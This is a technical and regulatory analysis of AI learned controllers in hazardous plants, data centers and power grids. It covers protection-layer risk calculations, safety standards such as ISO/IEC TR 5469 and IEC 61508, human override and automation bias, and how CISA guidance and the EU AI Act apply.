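Suppose the heater's flow control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. A low-flow alarm then sounds, and the operator misses it one time in ten. The trip fails on 0.005 of demands. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 a year.

The plant then installs a learned controller that reduces the flow to save pumping energy. This raises the rate of dangerous excursions tenfold, to one a year. If the controller uses the same flow sensor as the alarm, a false high reading can both cause an excursion and keep the alarm silent, so the alarm gets no credit for reducing risk.

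| Case | Excursions per year | Probability that the alarm fails | Probability that the trip fails | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| Learned controller | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Learned controller that shares the alarm's sensor | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 200 years |

The trip is equally reliable in all three cases, yet the risk rises a hundredfold. If the company accepts one such accident in 10,000 years, ordinary control meets the target, but the learned controller with the shared sensor exceeds it by a factor of 50. Closing that gap by improving the trip would require a failure probability of 0.0001, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Giving the alarm its own sensor is much cheaper and cuts the risk by a factor of ten. To meet the target, the plant would then have to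 reduce the excursions to one every five years, for example by keeping the learned controller further from the low-flow limit.

The last row is pessimistic, because a shared sensor defeats the alarm only when the sensor is at fault. If that accounts for a fifth of the excursions and bad decisions by the policy account for the rest, the alarm still works in most cases, and the total is

$$0.2\times1\times0.005+0.8\times0.1\times0.005=0.0014$$

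accidents a year. An analyst can treat the two causes as separate scenarios in this way, but only with evidence for the split, and few plants will have that for a new controller.

Extra protection layers count only if they stop the particular accident. *Examples of Active IPLs*, a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses a failure probability of 0.01 for a relief valve. Such a valve would cancel the whole hundredfold increase on a vessel whose hazard is overpressure, but it would not stop a heater tube from melting.

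### What the safety system cannot catch

An SIS acts only on the hazards that engineers have listed. Suppose a reactor has a trip for high temperature, and a learned controller runs it a few degrees cooler to save steam. The reaction slows, and unreacted material builds up. When the temperature rises again, the material reacts all at once, and by the time the trip acts there may be more heat than the cooling can remove. If operators never ran the reactor that cool, the original hazard study may not have considered this hazard. IEC requires engineers to record the demand rates they assumed and the expected sources of demand. A new controller can make both out of date, so installing one is a good reason to repeat the study.

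The controller can also move the process too fast for the trip to prevent damage. Suppose damage begins at 200 °C, the trip cuts off the fuel at 190 °C, and the temperature keeps rising at the same rate for two more minutes. If it rises by 3 °C a minute, it peaks at 196 °C. At 8 °C a minute, it reaches 206 °C, even though every part of the SIS worked as designed. A rate limit on the learned controller can help, but engineers need to account for the trip's response time when they set it.

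Damage that builds up while readings stay within their limits does not trigger a trip. A vessel designed for 10,000 heating and cooling cycles will last about 27 years at one cycle a day. If a learned controller cycles the vessel every two hours to follow the electricity price, it will last just over two years. The temperature may stay within its permitted range the whole time, so only an inspection or a count of the cycles would reveal the problem.

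Shared sensors are a particular problem for learned controllers because these controllers often use many measurements. In a hazardous plant, someone would have to compare the controller's inputs with those of every alarm and safety function. Retraining the controller with a new set of inputs could make an alarm or safety function less independent of it, even if nobody changed the alarm or safety function itself.

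*Bypassed functions* offer no protection. Staff bypass a trip to test a sensor or start up the plant, and sometimes forget to restore it. If the heater's trip is bypassed for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, its probability of failure rises from 0.005 to about 0.015, and it no longer meets SIL 2. IEC requires plans for clearing each bypass and suggests an alarm while one is active. When a safety function has a known fault and no backup, the plant has to shut down or reduce the risk by as much in other ways. Switching off the learned controller during a bypass would be a sensible precaution, since its policy probably has no input showing whether the trip works.

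A shutdown can also do harm. After a heater trips, staff have to clear any gas from the firebox and relight the burners in sequence, which can spoil the product or force a reactor or distillation column to restart. Kenexis reports that some companies, because of the cost, delay the trip to give the minimum-flame logic time to work. This can be safe because the tubes often take many minutes or longer to fail, but the delay uses up some of the time available for a correct shutdown. IEC requires designers to set a maximum rate of false trips and to identify actions that are safe alone but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare. A controller that upsets several units at once makes that combination more likely.

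### Data centers and power grids

Data-center cooling usually has simpler protection. Servers shut down when their processors get too hot, and chillers stop when the refrigerant pressure is too high or the water is close to freezing. These cut-outs use their own sensors and fixed logic, so a bad setpoint from a learned controller does not disable them. They protect the equipment but interrupt the service it provides, and one shutdown can lead to others. Suppose ten rows of servers each run at 80% of capacity and two rows overheat and shut down. If software moves their work to the other eight, those rows will run at 100% and give off more heat when cooling is already inadequate.

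On the grid, protective relays do a similar job to the heater's trip. An instrument transformer measures the current or voltage, the relay compares the reading with its settings, and a breaker disconnects the line or generator, often within a fraction of a second. If a breaker fails to open, backup relays open the breakers around it, which protects the equipment but disconnects a larger area.

A heater has a safe state, with the fuel off, but a grid as a whole does not. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, together carry 210 MW. Each carries 70 MW, so no relay trips. If one line fails, the other two carry 105 MW each. If they stay overloaded, their relays may disconnect them as well, and all 210 MW has to find another route. In that case, the relays have spread the outage even though each one worked correctly.

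For this reason, the layer-of-protection calculation does not carry over well to the grid. The formula assumes that the danger ends once a protection works, but a relay may put more load on the next line even when it works correctly. Grid operators instead keep enough spare capacity to withstand the loss of any one major component. In the example, the three lines should carry no more than 200 MW in total. A learned controller rewarded only for keeping each line within its rating could use up that margin without breaking any limit that a relay enforces. Its constraints therefore need to include the loads that would follow a failure.

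### AI inside the safety function

So far, the learned software has been outside the safety system. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, also considers AI inside it. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report notes that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It gives an example classification with six usage levels, which this section applies to the fired heater.

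| Usage level | Role of the AI | Heater example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | A neural network decides when to cut the fuel |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | Software flags a sensor that may be faulty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps write the trip logic |
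| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A forecasting tool runs on an isolated computer |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to fill the gaps in those standards. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. The software libraries under a neural network can be Class I, but a deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III because people cannot readily understand or verify its learned parameters. A simple model may count as Class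 I if engineers have analyzed and verified its learned parameters. The linear model that Google tested on its server floor might therefore be easier to approve than a neural network that controls the same valves.

Most learned controllers in hazardous plants seem to belong at Level C, since the Bureau of Indian Standards gives software that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as an example of that level. Read literally, the classification offers no accepted way to use a Class III model even at that level. It also allows learning in operation only at Level D, while software at Levels A to C can learn only during development. A controller that retrained every night would therefore have to be unable to affect the safety function, which is hard to argue if it controls the process that the function protects. One reason for the restriction is that each update moves the software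 further from the version that engineers tested.

These are not binding rules, since a technical report only gives guidance, according to the certification company Nemko. CISA gives firmer advice on language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

Requirements are being developed in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. The first part will cover AI within safety functions, AI tools for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect a system run by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN. The last of these is the usual arrangement for a learned controller in a hazardous plant. The third part will contain examples. Committee-stage voting on it closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, so it still had further stages to pass.

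Voting on part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and on part 3, which covers software, closed on November 13, 2026. The 2010 edition remains in force until the new one is published, which the 61508 Association expects in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

A draft scope of part 1 from BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to Class I algorithms, and to Class II in combination with TS 22440. It does not apply the standard to Class III algorithms, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs them. BSI's draft scope of part 3 is less clear, because it lists Classes II and III without stating whether the standard applies to them. If the published version follows part 1, a manufacturer could seek approval for some learned safety functions but would need both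 the standard and TS 22440.

Chemical plants would probably see the change first in the equipment they buy, because manufacturers design safety devices to IEC 61508. IEC 61511, which covers how a plant combines those devices with its control system, would need a separate revision.

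## Human override and the rules that require it

A safety instrumented system acts only when a reading crosses a preset limit. Before then, and for problems that no limit covers, the last protection is often an operator who can reject the software's commands or take back control. Most of the deployments described so far have this human override, and regulators rely on it too. But operators may become less prepared to use the override as the automation improves.

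### What an override needs

The operator has to notice the fault, understand it well enough to choose a response, and have time to carry it out. The system must also have a working manual mode, and the operator must be practiced in using it. If each of these five conditions held on 95% of occasions, independently of the others, all five would hold on only 77%. Operators also need to know that they may act without asking, and some at Yokkaichi evidently did not.

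The first two conditions are hard to meet in grid control rooms. Even a small or mid-sized transmission operator receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. Anderson and colleagues explain that experienced operators match what they see to patterns from earlier events. They think of one response, imagine its effects, and consider another only if the first seems inadequate. They also use computer simulations and simple checks. For example, if a line shows zero power flow, its breaker should be open, so the operator checks whether it is.

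Operators can decide quickly this way because they draw on long experience of how the system normally behaves, but a learned controller can change that behavior. During the tornado watch at Google's data center, the controller's settings looked wrong to the operators but were right. After several such cases, an operator may reasonably start to trust strange settings, and may then accept one that is a mistake.

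### How much time there is

For cooling, a rough estimate of the time available is

$$t=\frac{C\,\Delta T}{Q_{\text{in}}-Q_{\text{out}}}$$

where *C* is the heat needed to warm the system by one degree, Δ*T* is the warming it can tolerate, and the *Q* terms are the rates at which heat enters and leaves. Suppose a chilled-water loop holds 20 cubic meters of water, takes 1 MW of heat from servers and can warm by 5 °C before they are at risk. If the chillers stop, the operator has about seven minutes. If a poor setpoint leaves the chillers removing 90% of the heat, the operator has 70 minutes.

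The time a distillation column takes to reach a limit varies over a similar range. Suppose the bottom of the column can lose 5 cubic meters of liquid before the level reaches its limit. A slightly wrong valve setting that drains 5 cubic meters an hour more than flows in would take an hour to reach that limit. A wide-open valve that drains 50 cubic meters an hour more than flows in would take six minutes. The product may go off-spec before then, and a column often needs hours to settle after a disturbance.

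Grid operators have 15 minutes to correct a violation of the most critical limits, but a voltage collapse can take seconds. At least every 30 minutes, transmission operators must analyze what would happen if a line or generator failed. Anderson and colleagues report that operators usually run this analysis every five minutes, partly to leave time for repairs if the software fails to find a solution. A weakness that only this analysis reveals can therefore go unnoticed for almost five minutes.

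| Process | Moderate problem | Severe problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling loop (example above) | 70 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Distillation column (example above) | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Power grid | 15 minutes, for the most critical limits | Seconds, for a voltage collapse |

Suppose an operator needs two minutes to notice an alarm, five to find the cause and one to switch to manual, and the process takes another four to respond. The total of 12 minutes is fast enough for everything in the middle column but too slow for everything in the last. A late alarm also reduces the time available. If the cooling alarm sounds only after the water has warmed by 4 of the 5 degrees, 14 of the 70 minutes remain. Human override therefore protects mainly against slow faults, and fast ones need automatic fallback logic or an interlock.

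### Handing over without a jolt

Taking control back from a learned controller can itself upset the process. In the air-cooling loop from the first section, the setpoint is 20 °C and the PID controller opens the valve by 10 percentage points for each degree above it. Suppose a learned controller is holding the valve 60% open and the air is at 21 °C. The PID controller's proportional term contributes 10 points, and its integral term still holds 15 points from when the PID controller last ran the valve. If the PID controller takes over in this state, the valve drops from 60% to 25%, the air warms, and the controller spends the next several minutes correcting the disturbance from the handover.

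Control engineers avoid this with *bumpless transfer*. Just before the switch, the software sets the integral term *I* to

$$I=u_{\text{now}}-K e$$

where *u*<sub>now</sub> is the present valve opening and *Ke* is the proportional term. Here *I* becomes 60 − 10 = 50 points, so the PID output starts at 60% and moves gradually from there.

Setpoints cause the same trouble on a larger scale. If a learned controller has been holding chilled water at 9 °C and the old rules call for 6 °C, an immediate change could start several chillers at once. Some may then have to shut down when the water gets too cold, and they may not be allowed to restart for two hours. In a distillation column, a sudden increase in steam sends up a surge of vapor that can carry liquid with it and spoil the separation. Moving the water setpoint by 0.5 °C every five minutes would avoid the abrupt change but take half an hour.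 That delay is acceptable in a routine handover but not when the learned controller's setting is dangerous, so a plant needs both a gradual and a fast way to hand back control.

The operator also needs to know what the software had been compensating for. At one of the chiller plants run with Trane, the learned controller had raised a chiller's setpoint by 2 °F to offset a sensor disagreement. Restoring the usual setpoint would only have made the water colder than necessary. If the sensor had erred in the other direction, the same step would have made the water too warm, and the operator would have had no obvious reason to expect that.

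### The argument against relying on people

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it fails, often in a situation the designers did not foresee.

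People are badly suited to both tasks. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over requires a current picture of the process and skills that fade without use. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which is longer than the entire 12-minute response in the example above. She also warned that early automation depended on operators who had learned by running the plant manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

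Experiments support the claim about monitoring. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch the faults it missed. They caught 82% when the automation's reliability varied and only 33% when it was constant. They did much better when the gauges were their only task, so divided attention was part of the problem.

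*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated aid reports or recommends. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with students in a simulated flight task, some of whom had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice that reliable gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

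These were volunteers in short laboratory sessions, and professional operators know their equipment far better. But failures are much rarer in a working plant than in an experiment, and the 1993 result suggests that steady good performance by an automated system makes people check it less. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found automation bias in experts as well as novices. Direct evidence about learned controllers is missing. No published data from the deployments described here show how quickly operators noticed a fault or how well they ran the plant after taking over.

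### Does practice solve the problem?

Companies can reply that they introduce the software gradually and that operators can keep their skills by occasionally running the plant manually. At Yokkaichi, operators approved the software's valve settings for six months, which gave them a chance to learn how it behaved. But approving a setting is easier than choosing one, and any practice the approval phase provided ended when the software took direct control.

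The evidence for regular manual operation is better. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had some participants perform an automated task by hand for ten minutes after monitoring it for about 40 minutes. Those participants then detected significantly more automation failures than people who had only monitored it. This shows that a short spell of manual work can restore attention within an afternoon, but not that the same amount preserves a skill for years.

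For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even though they seldom practiced them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing instrument failures. If plant operators are similar, they will still know how to move a valve but may be slow to work out why a tank's level is falling. Running the plant manually on a quiet shift would then prepare them poorly for an emergency, and simulator sessions with faulty sensors and unexpected disturbances would be more useful.

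Regular manual shifts would give up only a small part of the steam saving. Suppose ten operators share the Yokkaichi column and each runs it by hand for one eight-hour shift a month. That is 80 hours, or about 11% of the time, and each operator makes roughly 32 rounds of valve adjustments. If the column uses its old amount of steam during those shifts, the reported saving of 40% falls to about 36%. One manual shift a month for the whole team would reduce the saving by less than half a percentage point, but each operator would then get a turn only every ten months.

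In the chiller-plant trials, the plants alternated daily between the learned controller and the old rules, which also showed staff that the fallback worked. Once a trial ends and the learned controller runs permanently, somebody has to schedule tests of the fallback.

### The December 2025 guidance

The most specific official advice on these questions is the guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA, Australia's cyber security center and their partner agencies. Its four principles are that owners should understand AI and its risks, decide whether a particular use makes sense in their plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

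Under the first principle, the agencies list model drift and the loss of manual skill among the risks. They suggest teaching staff to check the software's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Under the second principle, they tell owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. This principle also covers contracts with suppliers. Operators should have control over when to disable AI features, and vendors should tell their customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice.

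The third principle covers testing, which should start away from the production system. Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions because the models tend to fabricate plausible information. An operator who relies on a plausible but false explanation of an alarm could lose several of the minutes described in the examples above.

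The section on oversight states that "humans are responsible for functional safety." It calls for owners to keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs under a separate identity, and plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. Because trouble can escalate before operators are aware of it when AI directly influences control, the section also calls for points at which a person must step in, based on safety thresholds or readings from other sensors.

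The agencies also want operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor checks a controller every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and catches nine of the year's ten real faults. If it raises a false alarm on just 0.1% of checks, operators will get about 105 false alarms and nine real ones. After a few months, many would probably assume that an alarm is false.

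The guidance is voluntary, and it does not specify how often operators should run a plant manually, how quickly they should be able to take over, or how a company would demonstrate either. An owner could therefore nominally follow every recommendation even if the night shift had never controlled the process by hand.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties for only some systems. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heat or water. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) add that the user must be an organization that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a separate EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another.

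The Commission's list includes data-center services, electricity transmission, district heating and natural-gas treatment, but not petrochemicals. A European version of the Yokkaichi plant would therefore be outside this part of the Act, although the rules for AI in regulated products might still apply to some of its equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

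Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the people in charge must, among other things, be able to interpret the system's output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. They must also be able to interrupt the system, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that a stop button or similar mechanism should halt it in a safe state.

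The requirement for a safe halt is demanding for a cooling controller because servers keep producing heat after someone presses the stop button. Another controller has to take over smoothly, so a stop button without a tested fallback would do little to serve the requirement's purpose.

The provision on automation bias looks weaker. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent the bias, so telling operators about it is unlikely to be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A display that shows independent sensor readings beside each recommendation would probably help more than a warning in the manual. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who says too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

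None of these duties applies yet to AI in critical infrastructure. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated July 8, postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated that month.

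Many existing systems may avoid the duties for longer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that systems already in use by the December 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. How this applies to learned controllers is unclear. A controller that retrains every night changes its policy without changing its design, and two plants may buy the same product but run different policies.

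### Does the Act cover an energy optimizer?

The amended Act does not count AI as a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, efficiency or automation. Under the next paragraph of the Act, however, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes these as two separate routes, one based on a system's purpose and the other on the consequences of its failure. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* says the new paragraphs begin to apply on August 2, 2028. If that is right, companies would have to rely on the revised definition of a safety component for the first eight months.

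The answer for a learned controller therefore depends on what harm its failure could cause and whether other protections count. In its draft, the European Commission tells companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Since the draft predates the July amendment, the final version may treat backup systems differently. The table applies the current texts to systems like those in earlier sections, assuming that a European critical entity runs them.

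| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast for dispatch | No | The draft lists it as an example outside the category |
| Data-center cooling optimizer | Probably not | It saves energy, and independent cut-outs protect the equipment |
| Gas-treatment controller | Unclear | It saves steam and power, but a failure could let hydrogen sulfide through |
| Controller that corrects unsafe grid voltages | Probably | Preventing equipment damage is part of its purpose |
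| Automatic emergency load shedding | Probably | It acts to limit the consequences of a grid failure |

The draft's examples show how fine the distinctions can be. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or grid stability, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, in order to "enrich" decision-making. The draft also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances from the high-risk category because their link to harm is indirect, although it accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability.

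Counting backup protection makes sense when deciding whether one failure will hurt someone, but it can miss a change in how often that protection has to act. The learned controller in the fired-heater example made an accident at least ten times as likely, but a company could still argue that the controller was an optimizer backed by an independent safety system. The plant would have to revisit its safety analysis under IEC 61511 whether or not the AI Act classed the controller as high-risk.
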